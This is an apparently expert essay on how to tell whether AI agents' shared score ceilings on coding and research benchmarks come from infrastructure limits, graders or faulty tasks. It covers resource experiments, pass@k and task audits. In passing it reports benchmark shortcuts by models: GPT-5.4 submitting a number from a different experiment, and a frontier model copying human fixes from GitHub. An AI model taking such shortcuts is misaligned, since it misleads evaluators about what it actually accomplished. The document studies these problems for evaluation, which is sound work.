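The problem is clearest for the 27 of 500 tasks in Bulut's data that none of the 166 runs solved. Like the outcome matrix, the equation cannot show which of these tasks are broken and which are too hard. It would give any two from the same software project the same difficulty, because the data for each are 166 failures.

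The equation also has no term for impossible tasks, so the predicted chance of success approaches 100 percent on every task as ability increases, even if the task's grader rejects every correct answer. A forecast based on the equation would therefore show scores rising above the maximum that faulty tasks allow.

In Hardy and colleagues' pooled data, differences in difficulty between tasks of the same benchmark account for 33 percent of all variation in outcomes, and differences between benchmarks account for another 26 percent. The model's average effect accounts for 3 percent and the scaffold's for 2 percent. A study of model and scaffold shares leaves out the task and benchmark components because they do not affect comparisons between models tested under the same conditions.

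The shares can hint at a limit that affects some systems more than others. For example, a short time limit hurts slow scaffolds most, which would increase the scaffold's share of the variation. But the shares would still not reflect any effect that the limit has equally on all systems.

Studying a ceiling also means selecting systems with nearly equal scores, which leaves less variance for the method to divide. Liu and colleagues measured this effect on SWE-bench Verified with KR-20, an index that is near 1 when different sets of tasks would rank the systems in much the same way. KR-20 was 0.994 for all 134 entries, 0.940 for the top fifty, 0.722 for the top twenty and 0.475 for the top ten. The tasks were the same each time, so the drop came entirely from the choice of systems.

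Comparing only the leading models, whose scores vary less, has a similar effect in the invented benchmark. With 500 tasks and two scaffolds, lowering the model variance from 0.6 to 0.06 reduces the reliability of the model ranking from 0.75 to 0.23. Hardy and colleagues warn that low reliability among leading models does not mean that a benchmark is badly designed.

Selecting systems by score also creates a false relationship between model and scaffold. If two systems have equal ability, the one with the weaker model must have a better scaffold or a better match between the two. Among systems at a ceiling, weaker models will therefore tend to have better scaffolds, even if the full leaderboard shows no such relationship. The item response equation assumes that the effects are independent, so shares calculated only from the leaders would be misleading. If all the systems had the same ability,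 there would be no variance to divide and the shares would be undefined. Adding weaker systems restores the variance, but the shares then mostly describe how the weak systems differ from the strong ones.

The part of the equation that predicts difficulty from known features of the tasks could help to explain a ceiling. In Bulut's analysis, the software project explains only 7 percent of the variance in difficulty. Ge and colleagues used a language model to rate each task on features such as how complex the fix is. On SWE-bench Verified, their predictions for new tasks ranked a success above a failure 79.7 percent of the time when the ratings covered the task description and the code. Adding ratings that drew on the hidden tests raised this to 83.3 percent.

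The tests therefore help predict which tasks agents fail. Harder tasks may have more demanding tests, or the tests may reject good solutions. Ge and colleagues say that their experiments can't show whether the tests make a task difficult or only reveal a difficulty it already had. To find out, they suggest creating versions of a task that differ in one respect, such as the tests.

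## Changing what all the systems had in common

A crossed design varies the model and the scaffold, but all its runs may still share a time limit, containers, internet access, a model provider and a grader. To test whether one of these shared conditions is limiting scores, an evaluator changes it for every system and reruns the benchmark.

A shared condition can make two unequal models look equal. Bjarnason and colleagues measured averages of 34.4 percent for DeepSWE-preview and 34.9 percent for Devstral-2 over ten runs on SWE-bench Verified in the R2E-Gym scaffold. In the nano-agent scaffold, the averages were 31.4 and 63.5 percent, respectively. Testing both models in both scaffolds shows that the tie is an effect of R2E-Gym, but it would not reveal a tie caused by a time limit or grader that all the runs shared.

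The first sign of a shared limit is usually in the logs. Grouping failures by container, machine, provider and hour helps reveal it, because a fault tied to one of these produces a cluster of failures.

| Shared condition | Sign in the logs | What to change | How far to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, steps or time | Runs end at the limit while the agent is still making progress | Raise the limit for every system | Keep doubling until scores level off and few runs reach the limit |
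| Number of attempts | A system passes a task in one run and fails it in the next | Run every task several times | Five to ten attempts, and more on tasks that no system has solved |
| Memory and processors | Containers stop abruptly, often during installation or large tests | Raise the level at which the harness kills a container | Three times the stated requirement, then no cap |
| Network and packages | Downloads or imports fail in the same way in unrelated systems | Install what is missing, or open access to package servers only | Until the reference solution runs reliably |
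| Provider's interface | Rate-limit errors, empty replies, replies that break off | Use the model developer's own interface | Until the errors stop and a published score can be reproduced |
| Simulated user | The user leaves out or contradicts facts in its instructions | Have a different model play the user | At least two other models |
| Language model as grader | Equivalent answers receive different verdicts | Regrade the saved answers with another model and with people | Enough rejected answers to estimate the error rate |

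### The same error in unrelated systems

One CORE-Bench task runs a PyTorch classifier that starts 16 helper processes, which communicate through socket files. The operating system allows at most 108 bytes for the path to a socket file, and the task folder's path was longer than that, so the program crashed. Nadgir and colleagues describe this crash in four runs, by two models in three scaffolds. All four agents found the cause and turned off the helper processes. Three passed. The fourth was the Claude Code run in which Opus 4.6 had the right value but ran out of time.

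When systems with different models and scaffolds hit the same error, the environment is the likely source. But an environment fault does not always stop every system. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both ran the same task in CORE-Agent, where the links to the data pointed to the wrong folder. Opus 4.6 repaired the links and passed, while GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from a different experiment. The outcome matrix records this as a difference between the models.

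Kapoor and colleagues used Docent, a tool in which a language model searches agent logs, to look for such barriers in 1,634 runs. They counted crashed browsers, missing files, packages that would not load and similar problems. On CORE-Bench, 40 percent of failed runs and 11 percent of successful runs met at least one barrier. The figures were 56 and 2 percent on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, and 44 and 28 percent on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems.

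These barriers may not have caused the failures. Kapoor and colleagues point out that if one were removed, the agent might simply go on to make another mistake. To find out, an evaluator would have to save the run's state at the barrier, correct the problem and let the agent continue, but Kapoor and colleagues did not have the computing budget for this.

A shared fault can also raise scores. Kapoor and colleagues first ran all their models on tau-bench's airline tasks in a scaffold from the benchmark's official code repository, which adds worked examples to the prompt. After spending about $1,000, they found from the logs that the examples included tasks from the test. They discarded every result from that scaffold. Comparing the models could not have exposed the leak, because all of them received the same examples. Removing the examples, or replacing them with tasks from outside the test,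 would show how much the examples had raised scores.

### Scores at different budgets

A score-against-budget curve plots the percentage of tasks solved against the tokens, time, steps or money allowed per task. In this invented example, two systems tie at 60 percent with a limit of 1 million tokens:

| Tokens allowed per task | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 41 | 30 |
| 500,000 | 54 | 46 |
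| 1 million | 60 | 60 |
| 2 million | 61 | 70 |
| 4 million | 61 | 74 |

System A has levelled off, so more tokens would not help it, but System B was still improving when it reached the limit. If all the leading systems are still improving at the benchmark's limit, the limit is at least part of the reason for the shared ceiling.

One run with a high limit can give the whole curve. The score at a smaller budget is the share of tasks the system solved within that budget. This works only if the agent isn't told its limit. Epoch AI's standard scaffold for SWE-bench Verified tells the model how many tokens it has left after every turn, and a model with fewer tokens left may work differently. With such a scaffold, each point on the curve needs its own run.

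The logs also give an upper bound on the gain from a higher limit. Apart from luck, and again assuming that agents don't adapt to the limit, raising it can change only the runs that reached it. Nadgir and colleagues found 17 timeouts in 390 runs on CORE-Bench, so more time could have raised the average score by at most 4.4 points, and probably by less, since most of those agents were stuck in failed repairs. However, nine of the timeouts occurred in OpenCode, where they made up 7.7 percent of runs, while Codex CLI had none under the same 45-minute limit.

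The Terminal-Bench maintainers set the limits for version 4.0 by first running the tasks with far more resources than the tasks seemed to need, then choosing a level that did not affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which leading models rarely or never reach. Sonnet 5 still ran out of time on some tasks and sometimes exceeded its maximum output length. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5.

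The same budget can restrict one model much more than another. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which one scaffold used its token budget three to seven times more effectively with some models than with others. Even if only some systems stop at the limit, an evaluator should raise it for all of them so that the scores stay comparable.

In September 2025, Terminal-Bench's leaderboard included a score from an agent that had run with the wrong time limits. The company OpenBlock Labs had given its agent 30 minutes for every task, although most tasks had a limit of five minutes (Terminal-Bench, *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts*, 2025). The change lengthened the limit on 75 tasks and shortened it on three. The maintainers withdrew the score until the company reran the agent with the correct limits. The agent came first again, so its lead did not depend on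 the extra time.

### Repeated attempts and pass@k

The number of attempts is also a budget. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts at a task succeeds. If a system makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. Averaging the estimate over all tasks gives the benchmark's pass@k, and with k = 1 this is the ordinary average score.

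Substituting the observed success rate, c/n, for p in the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k underestimates pass@k on average. For a task with two successes in ten attempts, this gives a pass@5 of 67 percent, while the standard estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 78 percent.

Suppose two systems each make ten attempts at each of 100 tasks. System A solves 60 tasks every time and never solves the other 40. System B solves 52 every time, solves each of another 40 in two attempts out of ten, and never solves the last eight. Both solve an average of 60 percent of the tasks per attempt.

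| Attempts allowed (k) | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 60% | 83% |
| 10 | 60% | 92% |

System B's single-attempt score is low mostly because the system is unreliable, since it can solve 92 of the tasks. System A has reached a firm limit under these test conditions, but the table does not show whether hard tasks, faulty graders or something else caused it. If several systems share a ceiling and all behave like system B, the tasks are within their ability.

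If a system fails all ten attempts at a task, its estimated pass@k is zero for every k, but *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that its true chance of success may still be above zero. A system with a 26 percent chance of success per attempt would fail all ten about 5 percent of the time, and one with a 3 percent chance would fail 100 in a row about as often. The paper also notes that pass@k describes the current model and does not limit what further training could achieve.

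The attempts have to be independent. *ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on faster training of agents, sets out suitable rules. Each attempt starts with a fresh environment and no memory of earlier attempts, and the agent gets no feedback from the grader between attempts. The evaluator may replace an attempt spoiled by an infrastructure fault but must keep the original in the record. Refusals, mistakes and exhausted budgets count as failures. Otherwise, an evaluator could rerun attempts that timed out until they passed, and the score would not reflect the effect of the time limit.

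*UpBench* (2025), a benchmark of freelance jobs, multiplies pass@k by p_max, a number between 0 and 1, so the score approaches p_max instead of 100 percent as the number of attempts grows. This number represents restrictions such as running time, money and rate limits, as well as the agent's weaknesses. It describes a ceiling but does not identify its cause. If the recorded attempts already ran under those restrictions, multiplying by p_max counts their effect twice.

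Unlimited attempts reward guessing. An agent that picks at random among four answers has a 25 percent chance of being right on a single attempt, but a 94 percent chance of being right at least once in ten. Agent benchmarks also contain guessable tasks. In the original CORE-Bench, one question asked for the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could infer from the order in which the plotting software assigns colours. On coding tasks, more attempts also make it more likely that an incomplete patch will pass weak tests.

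An evaluator can measure this effect by running a script that only guesses, with as many attempts as the agent gets. A companion measure, pass^k, estimates the chance that all k attempts succeed. With ten attempts, the random guesser would score about one in a million. A task with a high pass@k and a very low pass^k needs a closer look, because the result could come from either an able but unreliable agent or a guesser.

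### Memory, processors and packages

The most detailed study of computing resources is Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system treated this amount as a hard limit and killed any container that exceeded it, even briefly, while the benchmark's own leaderboard used a more lenient system. To measure the difference, Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same scaffold under six settings, from strict enforcement to no limit.

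| Resources allowed | Runs ending in an infrastructure error | Change in score from strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | Within noise (p = 0.40) |
| No cap | 0.5% | +6 points (p < 0.01) |

Extra resources, up to three times the recommended amount, prevented crashes but barely changed the score, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the score rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6 points, so more than half of the gain must have come from runs that would not have hit an infrastructure error. The bound that works for timeouts does not hold here, because extra memory also lets an agent take a different approach.

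In `bn-fit-modify`, for example, a task that involves fitting a statistical model, some models begin by installing a large set of Python packages, and under strict limits the container runs out of memory before they have written any code. Others implement the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. Strict limits therefore favour agents that use few resources, while agents that make good use of heavy tools do better when the limits are generous.

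The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Anthropic raised the available memory to five times the baseline on 227 problems, with ten attempts at each, and the score rose by 1.54 points. Memory is therefore unlikely to explain much of a ceiling on that benchmark, at least for the models and baseline Anthropic used.

For routine testing, Anthropic recommends setting both a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the harness kills the container. The two should be close enough that the score is the same at either, and on Terminal-Bench 2.0 a limit of three times the guaranteed amount met this condition. An evaluator investigating a ceiling should also test with no limit, because the gain appeared only above three times the guaranteed amount.

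Missing or outdated packages can make a task impossible for every system. The easiest test is to run the reference solution in the same container. If it fails, the agents had no fair chance of passing. In some of the 16 SWE-bench Verified tasks that Epoch AI omits, the tests need a network connection or the installed package versions conflict. Systems on another SWE-bench leaderboard have solved 11 of the 16, so most of these tasks are possible in a suitable environment.

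An environment can also deteriorate. Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of its 89 tasks in May 2026. Nine of these depended on outside software or websites that had changed since the benchmark's release, and eight allowed too few resources for at least one valid solution. After the repairs, every task had been solved at least once, and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 had the largest gain, 12.1 percent. Some of the improvement came from corrected instructions and tests, so it does not measure the environment's effect alone.

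Giving agents full internet access is a poor way to test whether missing packages caused their failures, because agents can then also look up answers. When the software company Cursor restricted internet access and removed later project history, Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent. Allowing access only to package servers avoids most of this problem.

### Providers, simulated users and graders

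Most evaluators reach a model through a provider's API, and requests can fail before the model answers. Epoch AI tested several openly available models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, changing only the provider. It averaged four runs, retried failed requests up to three times and counted any remaining errors as wrong answers. Scores varied between providers for every model. Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits, and others returned empty or incomplete replies.

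When Epoch AI ran GPT-OSS on Amazon Bedrock through the reseller OpenRouter, the model performed the same at all three levels of reasoning effort because the setting did not get through.

The API used to call a model can also affect its score. Many evaluators use OpenAI's older Chat Completions API because almost every provider supports it. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reports gains of up to 3 percent on SWE-bench Verified from its newer Responses API, and MiniMax reports a 23-point gain on tau-bench from its own API. Using Chat Completions for every model may therefore lower several models' scores at once.

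Some of these faults leave little trace in the results. Kapoor and colleagues found that when a scaffold does not report a rate-limit error, the harness records the error as a wrong answer. Providers can also replace a model without changing its name, as Together AI did with DeepSeek R1. The evaluator should therefore save the raw replies, the error codes and the date of each run.

Reproducing a known score is a useful check on the whole setup. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) fixed faults in its evaluation framework and then reproduced the scores OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. If the scores match, the new setup probably has no faults of its own, but both organisations' setups could still share one.

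On tau-bench, the language model that plays the customer is another shared component. If it omits a booking number, even a perfect agent may fail. Epoch AI says the choice of this model can have a sizable effect on scores, though it gives no figure. To test whether the customer model causes a shared ceiling, an evaluator can replace it while keeping the agents the same. Using one model for both roles makes the result harder to interpret, because a provider fault would affect both sides of the conversation.

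A language model that grades answers is easier to test than the agents' environment or resources, because the evaluator can regrade the saved answers without running any agent again. Terminal-Bench's version numbers reflect whether a change requires new runs or only new grading.

Agreement between two model graders is some evidence that they are right, but they may make the same mistakes, so people should also check a sample. In Kapoor and colleagues' log analysis, human reviewers checked 49 instruction violations that a model had flagged on AssistantBench and confirmed 87 percent of them. They read only flagged runs, so the figure doesn't measure how many violations the model missed. When a grader is suspected of causing a ceiling, reviewers should concentrate on the answers it rejected, because any work it wrongly failed would be among them.

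### Separating conditions that interact

Changing one condition at a time can miss a limit when another limit takes over immediately. Suppose some tasks need both more time and more memory:

| | Standard memory | More memory |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard time** | 60% | 61% |
| **More time** | 61% | 70% |

Raising both limits adds 10 points, but raising either alone adds only 1, so either result alone suggests that the limit matters little. If the evaluator starts from the generous setting, restoring either limit lowers the score by 9 points. The interaction is 70 − 61 − 61 + 60, or 8 points.

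By contrast, the CORE-Bench run that hit the socket error and then ran out of time would probably have succeeded with either a shorter folder path or a longer time limit alone. Adding up the separate gains from the two changes would count that task twice.

The evaluator can start by relaxing all the suspect conditions together. If the scores don't change, one experiment has tested them all. If the scores rise, the evaluator can restore the original conditions one at a time to see which ones lower the scores again. If two conditions seem to interact, it is worth running all four combinations of original and relaxed settings. The evaluator should also compare outcomes task by task, because a gain from more time could cancel a loss from a different provider and leave the total unchanged.

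Epoch AI took the first of these steps on SWE-bench Verified. On 12 February 2026 it upgraded the scaffold, environments and token limits and tested key models again. It reports that performance improved "significantly", without giving a figure. The old setup had therefore held scores down, but because all three changed at once, the result does not show which was responsible. The new limits are 2 million tokens of uncached input and output and 20 million tokens of input reused from earlier turns. Epoch AI has seen models reach them only in abnormal cases, such as getting stuck in a loop, so token limits are unlikely to explain a ceiling in the new results.

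If changing a shared condition leaves scores flat, that rules out the condition as a limit only over the range tested, and only for effects large enough to detect. If Anthropic had stopped at three times the recommended resources, it would have found no significant effect and missed the later gain. METR's test with four times as many tokens likewise covers only one model in one scaffold. With 500 tasks, one run at each setting and 13 percent of outcomes flipping between runs, the 90 percent interval around an observed change of zero still includes a real gain of up to 2.7 points.

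Even if precise measurements show that scores stay the same when each resource is increased, faulty tasks could still be causing the shared ceiling, because extra time and memory can't make up for a requirement missing from the task description.

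## Auditing the tasks that systems fail

If scores stay flat after the evaluator has relaxed every shared limit, the next step is to audit the tasks by reading them. The evaluator checks whether an agent that did what a task asked would pass, and whether one that did not would fail. This audit is slow, but the outcome matrix can't replace it.

### Choosing the tasks and running the reference solution

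The audit starts with the tasks that no leading system solves, since a fault in one of them lowers every score, and then moves to tasks that systems solve only occasionally. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. An evaluator should also audit a random sample of tasks that the systems pass, as a control.

Before anyone reads a task, the evaluator submits the reference solution, which has to pass, and an empty answer, which has to fail. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran both checks on all 642 tasks in their corrected version of SWE-bench Pro. In one original task, the container lacked security software that a test needed, so the test did not run and the grader counted it as a failure whatever the agent had written.

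Submitting an empty answer can reveal the opposite fault, a task that an agent passes without doing any work. Some airline tasks in tau-bench ask for something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the right outcome is an unchanged booking. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent that returned nothing passed 38 percent of the airline tasks, while one built on GPT-4o passed 35 percent. The paper's checklist for benchmark developers also recommends inspecting outliers. Easy tasks that agents consistently fail may be impossible, and hard tasks that they pass while failing easier ones may contain shortcuts.

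A passing reference solution shows only that the tests accept one answer. They may reject others that are just as good.

### Comparing the task statement with the tests

The reviewer has to decide whether every reasonable solution would pass. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) breaks this question into steps. The reviewer first lists everything the tests require, including names, exact values, order and error messages. The reviewer then marks each requirement as given in the task statement, settled by convention or existing code, or open. For each open requirement, the reviewer tries to describe a reasonable, correct solution that would fail. If there is no such solution, the test is fair.

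The SWE-bench Verified task pylint-4551 has an over-strict test. The issue is a request to show type hints in the diagrams that a tool draws of Python code. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the human developers created for their fix and which the issue doesn't mention. If an agent solves the problem without a function of that name, the test file stops with an import error.

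In sympy-18199, the tests cover more than the task statement asks for. The statement describes only one issue, which is that `nthroot_mod`, a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic, sometimes leaves out the root zero. The developers fixed this together with two other issues in the same function, and their tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the missing root correctly and then failed the tests for the other two issues.

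An unstated requirement is not always a fault, because a developer can often infer the missing detail from nearby code, such as which type of error a library normally raises. For its later audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI gave its auditing agents access to each project's repository so that they could check whether details could be inferred this way.

Auditors also need to agree on how much ambiguity to tolerate. Aggarwal and Hu count a task as overspecified if the tests reject even one reasonable solution. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) set a higher bar in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* by asking whether most of five competent developers would write something that the tests reject.

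### Reading attempts and agreeing on labels

Failed attempts reveal faults that are easy to overlook in the task files. Dan and colleagues first had a language model compare each task's instructions with its tests and reference solution, and flagged 161 tasks. They then ran four systems on every task and had a model read the failures, which added another 39. In a task from the security scanner vuls, two systems followed the instructions and reported an application as `Sample.app`. The test expected `Sample` because the reference solution removes the `.app` ending, a step missing from the instructions.

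A failed attempt does not prove that a test is unfair, since the attempt may be wrong. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), an audit of 2,265 training tasks, requires evidence from running the code. To show that a test is too strict, the auditing models have to write an alternative solution and show that the test rejects it. Two families of models reviewed each other's solutions and debated the result on 374 tasks, usually because their ratings disagreed or were unsure. This cleared 171 tasks. Of the 1,091 tasks finally judged to have over-strict tests, both families upheld that verdict on 963, and only one family upheld it on the other 128. Running an alternative solution cannot settle whether it is correct, so someone still has to judge that.

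Several experts should label each task without seeing one another's answers. On SWE-bench Verified, at least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked the faults they reported. On SWE-bench Pro, five engineers judged each task from its statement, tests and reference solution before looking at any model's attempts. They escalated disagreements for further review. The engineers in Dan and colleagues' study had to cite the file and line behind each decision, and rejected the flags on 45 of 200 tasks. If experts still disagree about a task, the evaluator can report results with and without it.

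### The results of OpenAI's two audits

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks audited | 138 that o3 did not solve consistently | 286 that an automated filter flagged |
| Judged faulty | 82 | 200 by agents, 249 by engineers |
| Share of the audited tasks | 59.4% | 69.9% and 87.1% |
| Share of the whole benchmark | 16.4% | 27.4% and 34.1% |

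The headline figures for the two benchmarks, 59.4 percent and about 30 percent, have different denominators. When all tasks in each benchmark are counted, OpenAI found faults in a larger share of SWE-bench Pro.

On SWE-bench Verified, 49 of the 82 faulty tasks had tests that enforced a particular implementation, as in pylint-4551. Another 26 had tests for functions that the statement did not ask for, as in sympy-18199, and seven had other problems.

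In the agents' review of SWE-bench Pro, a researcher made the final decision on each task. OpenAI found the same two kinds of fault in the benchmark, along with misleading statements and tests that covered too little of the requested work. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in about 69 tasks (9.4 percent of the benchmark), compared with 30 tasks (4.1 percent) in the agents' review. The two reviews were closer elsewhere, and the engineers' judgments overlapped with the agents' categories in 74 percent of cases.

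### The implied maximum

If 82 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are faulty, the maximum honest score is (500 − 82)/500, or 83.6 percent. This calculation assumes that no system can honestly pass any of the 82, and that a good enough system could pass all of the other 418.

Systems do pass faulty tasks, by guessing or from memory. Together, Bulut's 166 runs solved all but 27 of the 500 tasks, including at least 55 of the 82 faulty ones. If the 31 almost impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved are all among the 82, a system that solved them and the other 418 would score 89.8 percent. Leaderboard scores can therefore exceed 83.6 percent, and later systems' scores did. The limit for honest scores may also be slightly above 83.6 percent, since a good guess based on the project's conventions is legitimate.

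The assumption about the other 418 tasks is safer. At most 27 of them are unsolved in Bulut's data. Even if all 27 were impossible, 391 tasks would remain, and the maximum score would be 78.2 percent.

On SWE-bench Pro, the calculated maximum is too low. It is 72.6 percent using the agents' count of broken tasks and 65.9 percent using the engineers' count, but the best system had already reached 80.3 percent, or 587 tasks. That system must have passed at least 56 of the tasks that the agents called broken and at least 105 of those that the engineers called broken.

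Weak tests explain part of the excess. Counting tasks with weak tests as possible raises the maximum to 76.7 percent by the agents' count and 75.4 percent by the engineers', both still below 80.3 percent. Copying could explain some of the rest. Dan and colleagues found that one frontier model had copied the human fix from GitHub on 351 solved tasks. When they blocked the site, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks.

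### Faults that raise scores

An audit of failed tasks mainly finds faults that lower scores, because wrong solutions that pass never come up for review. Nadgir and colleagues avoided this on CORE-Bench Hard, the hardest version of CORE-Bench, by checking both failed and successful runs. They checked whether the agent had in fact reproduced the paper and given a defensible answer in the failed runs, and whether it had skipped the reproduction or done the wrong calculation in the successful ones. They also checked all runs for whether the answer was already in a file that came with the code.

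An audit of the original benchmark's 45 tasks found 15 errors, including wrong stored answers and unsolvable tasks, and 20 tasks that allowed shortcuts. Many of these faults became visible only once agents could get far into the tasks, so evaluators should repeat audits as systems improve. In a companion set on other scientific fields, Nadgir and colleagues removed 12 tasks and edited eight, then removed five more because of failures in later runs.

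In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for wrong solutions that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. They had a language model write extra tests, then ran these on the human fix and on patches that had passed the original tests. When the results differed, two of the researchers inspected the case. One task was to make a curve-fitting function in the plotting library seaborn handle missing data. The original test covered only data with gaps in both variables, so it accepted a patch that crashed when just one variable had a gap.

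The extra tests showed that the original tests were too weak for 26 of the 500 tasks. On those tasks, 92 of the 584 patches that had passed were wrong. Yu and colleagues also corrected the program that reads test results from the logs, which raised the number of wrongly accepted patches to 169.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), including some of the same researchers, found a much larger problem with a later method in *SWE-ABS*. They wrote tests for code that the original tests did not reach, and created plausible but wrong patches to see which ones passed. They strengthened the tests for about half of SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected 19.8 percent of the passing patches from the top 30 agents and lowered the leading score from 78.8 to 62.2 percent.

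Stronger tests can introduce unstated requirements. UTBoost treats the human fix as the standard for correct behavior, so the researchers had to judge whether each difference from it was a real error. Correcting only lenient tests or only over-strict ones also skews the results. When Aggarwal and Hu relaxed over-strict tests, one entry's score rose from 78.8 to 87.8 percent.

METR had four maintainers from three software projects review 296 AI-written patches and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They approved 68 percent of the human patches, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. A model with 34 percent approval would therefore score 50 percent. The adjusted scores averaged 24 points below the scores from automated tests. Even after the adjustment, roughly half of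 the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

The gap does not measure how often the tests accept wrong solutions. Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's standards, but rejected others because they failed to fix the problem or broke other code. The agents also had no chance to revise their work after a review, which human developers usually do.

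METR's study found less evidence of over-strict tests than OpenAI's did, but its sample was small and it measured something different. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a wrongly rejected patch on only one task (a 95 percent interval of about 1 to 18 percent of tasks). OpenAI selected tasks that a strong model often failed and checked whether their tests could reject a correct solution, whereas METR checked whether particular failed patches were good enough to merge. A task can have an unfair test and still receive mostly wrong solutions, so the number of faulty tasks is a poor guide to how many points a system has lost.

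### Reviewers' expectations and blind controls

Reviewers who know that strong systems failed a task may look harder for a fault, or treat an ordinary ambiguity as unfair. Three experts reviewed each task before OpenAI included it in SWE-bench Verified, but later reviewers judged 82 of those tasks faulty. The later reviewers may have been more thorough, or the models' failures may have influenced them.

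On SWE-bench Pro, the engineers formed an opinion before seeing any attempts, but they reviewed only tasks that a filter had already flagged. None of these tasks had "not broken" as its most common label. Because the engineers reviewed no unflagged tasks, the audit cannot show how often they would have called an ordinary task broken, or whether the 445 tasks that the filter passed over have faults.

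The remedy is to mix in tasks that systems pass and hide all results from the reviewers. They record a label, then read the attempts and record whether it changes. If reviewers flag a share f of the failed tasks, catch a share r of the truly faulty ones and wrongly flag a share w of the sound ones, the true share of faulty tasks is

(f − w) / (r − w)

Suppose OpenAI's reviewers caught every fault on SWE-bench Verified but also flagged 20 percent of sound tasks. The true share of faulty tasks would then be (59.4 − 20)/(100 − 20), or 49 percent. That is 68 tasks instead of 82, which raises the implied maximum score from 83.6 to 86.4 percent. A control sample of passed tasks gives an estimate of w, the share of sound tasks wrongly flagged, but experts should recheck those flags because some will point to real faults that the systems got around.

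Wang and colleagues tested whether their automated auditor was biased in this way when given agents' logs. On most benchmarks, it flagged a fair number of tasks that agents had passed, sometimes more than a version without the logs did. It therefore didn't flag only failed tasks, but it could still have been more likely to flag a task because an agent had failed it. A more direct test would give it the same task twice, once with a failed attempt and once with a successful one.

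### Screening a whole benchmark

Automated screening makes it affordable to check every task, including those that systems pass. Wang and colleagues' tool, Auto Benchmark Audit, uses a language model agent to inspect a task's files and, optionally, the logs of previous runs. They applied it to 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks for roughly $0.60 per task. It reported major problems in 25.7 percent of the tasks overall and in 14.1 percent of those from the coding benchmarks.

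In a Terminal-Bench task, for example, an agent has to run an old version of Windows in an emulator and allow programs to control the keyboard. The test connects to the emulator through a file at a specific path that the instructions don't mention.

The tool is useful for finding possible faults but not for a final count of them. Terminal-Bench's maintainers had independently repaired 21 faults of the kinds it looks for, and the tool found 14 of them. People who checked 56 major problems it had reported from task files alone fully agreed with 73 percent. Agreement was 92 percent for 25 findings on SWE-bench Verified that were also based on logs. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes a similar tool, which checks the instructions, reference solution, grading script and environment against one another and leaves the decision to experts.

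Aggarwal and Hu focused on over-strict tests. Two language models from different developers read each task's statement and tests, but not the reference solution or any attempts, and a task was flagged only if both judged the tests too strict. On tasks with known labels, this method caught 89 percent of the over-strict tests and wrongly flagged 4 percent of the fair ones. It flagged 117 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23.4 percent) and 258 of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro (35 percent).

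Correcting for reviewer errors lowers the SWE-bench Verified figure only slightly, from 23.4 percent to (23.4 − 4)/(89 − 4), or 22.8 percent, because the missed and false flags nearly cancel out. But the error rates come from tasks with known labels, which were clear cases, and may be higher on borderline tasks. Some flagged tasks can also still be solved. The top 30 entries solved 31 percent of the 117 flagged tasks on average, and the leaders scored 79.2 percent, above the 76.6 percent that would be the maximum if all the flagged tasks were impossible.

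Another kind of screen uses only the outcome matrix. If a benchmark measures one general ability, systems that do well overall should also do better on each task. The item-total correlation measures this for a single task:

r = covariance of X and S / (standard deviation of X × standard deviation of S)

where X is 1 for each system that solved the task and 0 for the others, and S is each system's total score. Suppose six systems score 80, 78, 76, 50, 48 and 46, and only the bottom three solve a certain task. The correlation is −0.99, which is a good reason to inspect the task.

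*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) tested this and related measures on sets of questions. The main test used the average correlation between a question and all the others, and experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark where the method worked best, 84 percent of those questions had real faults. On one arithmetic question, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", which penalized models that wrote prices the way the question did.

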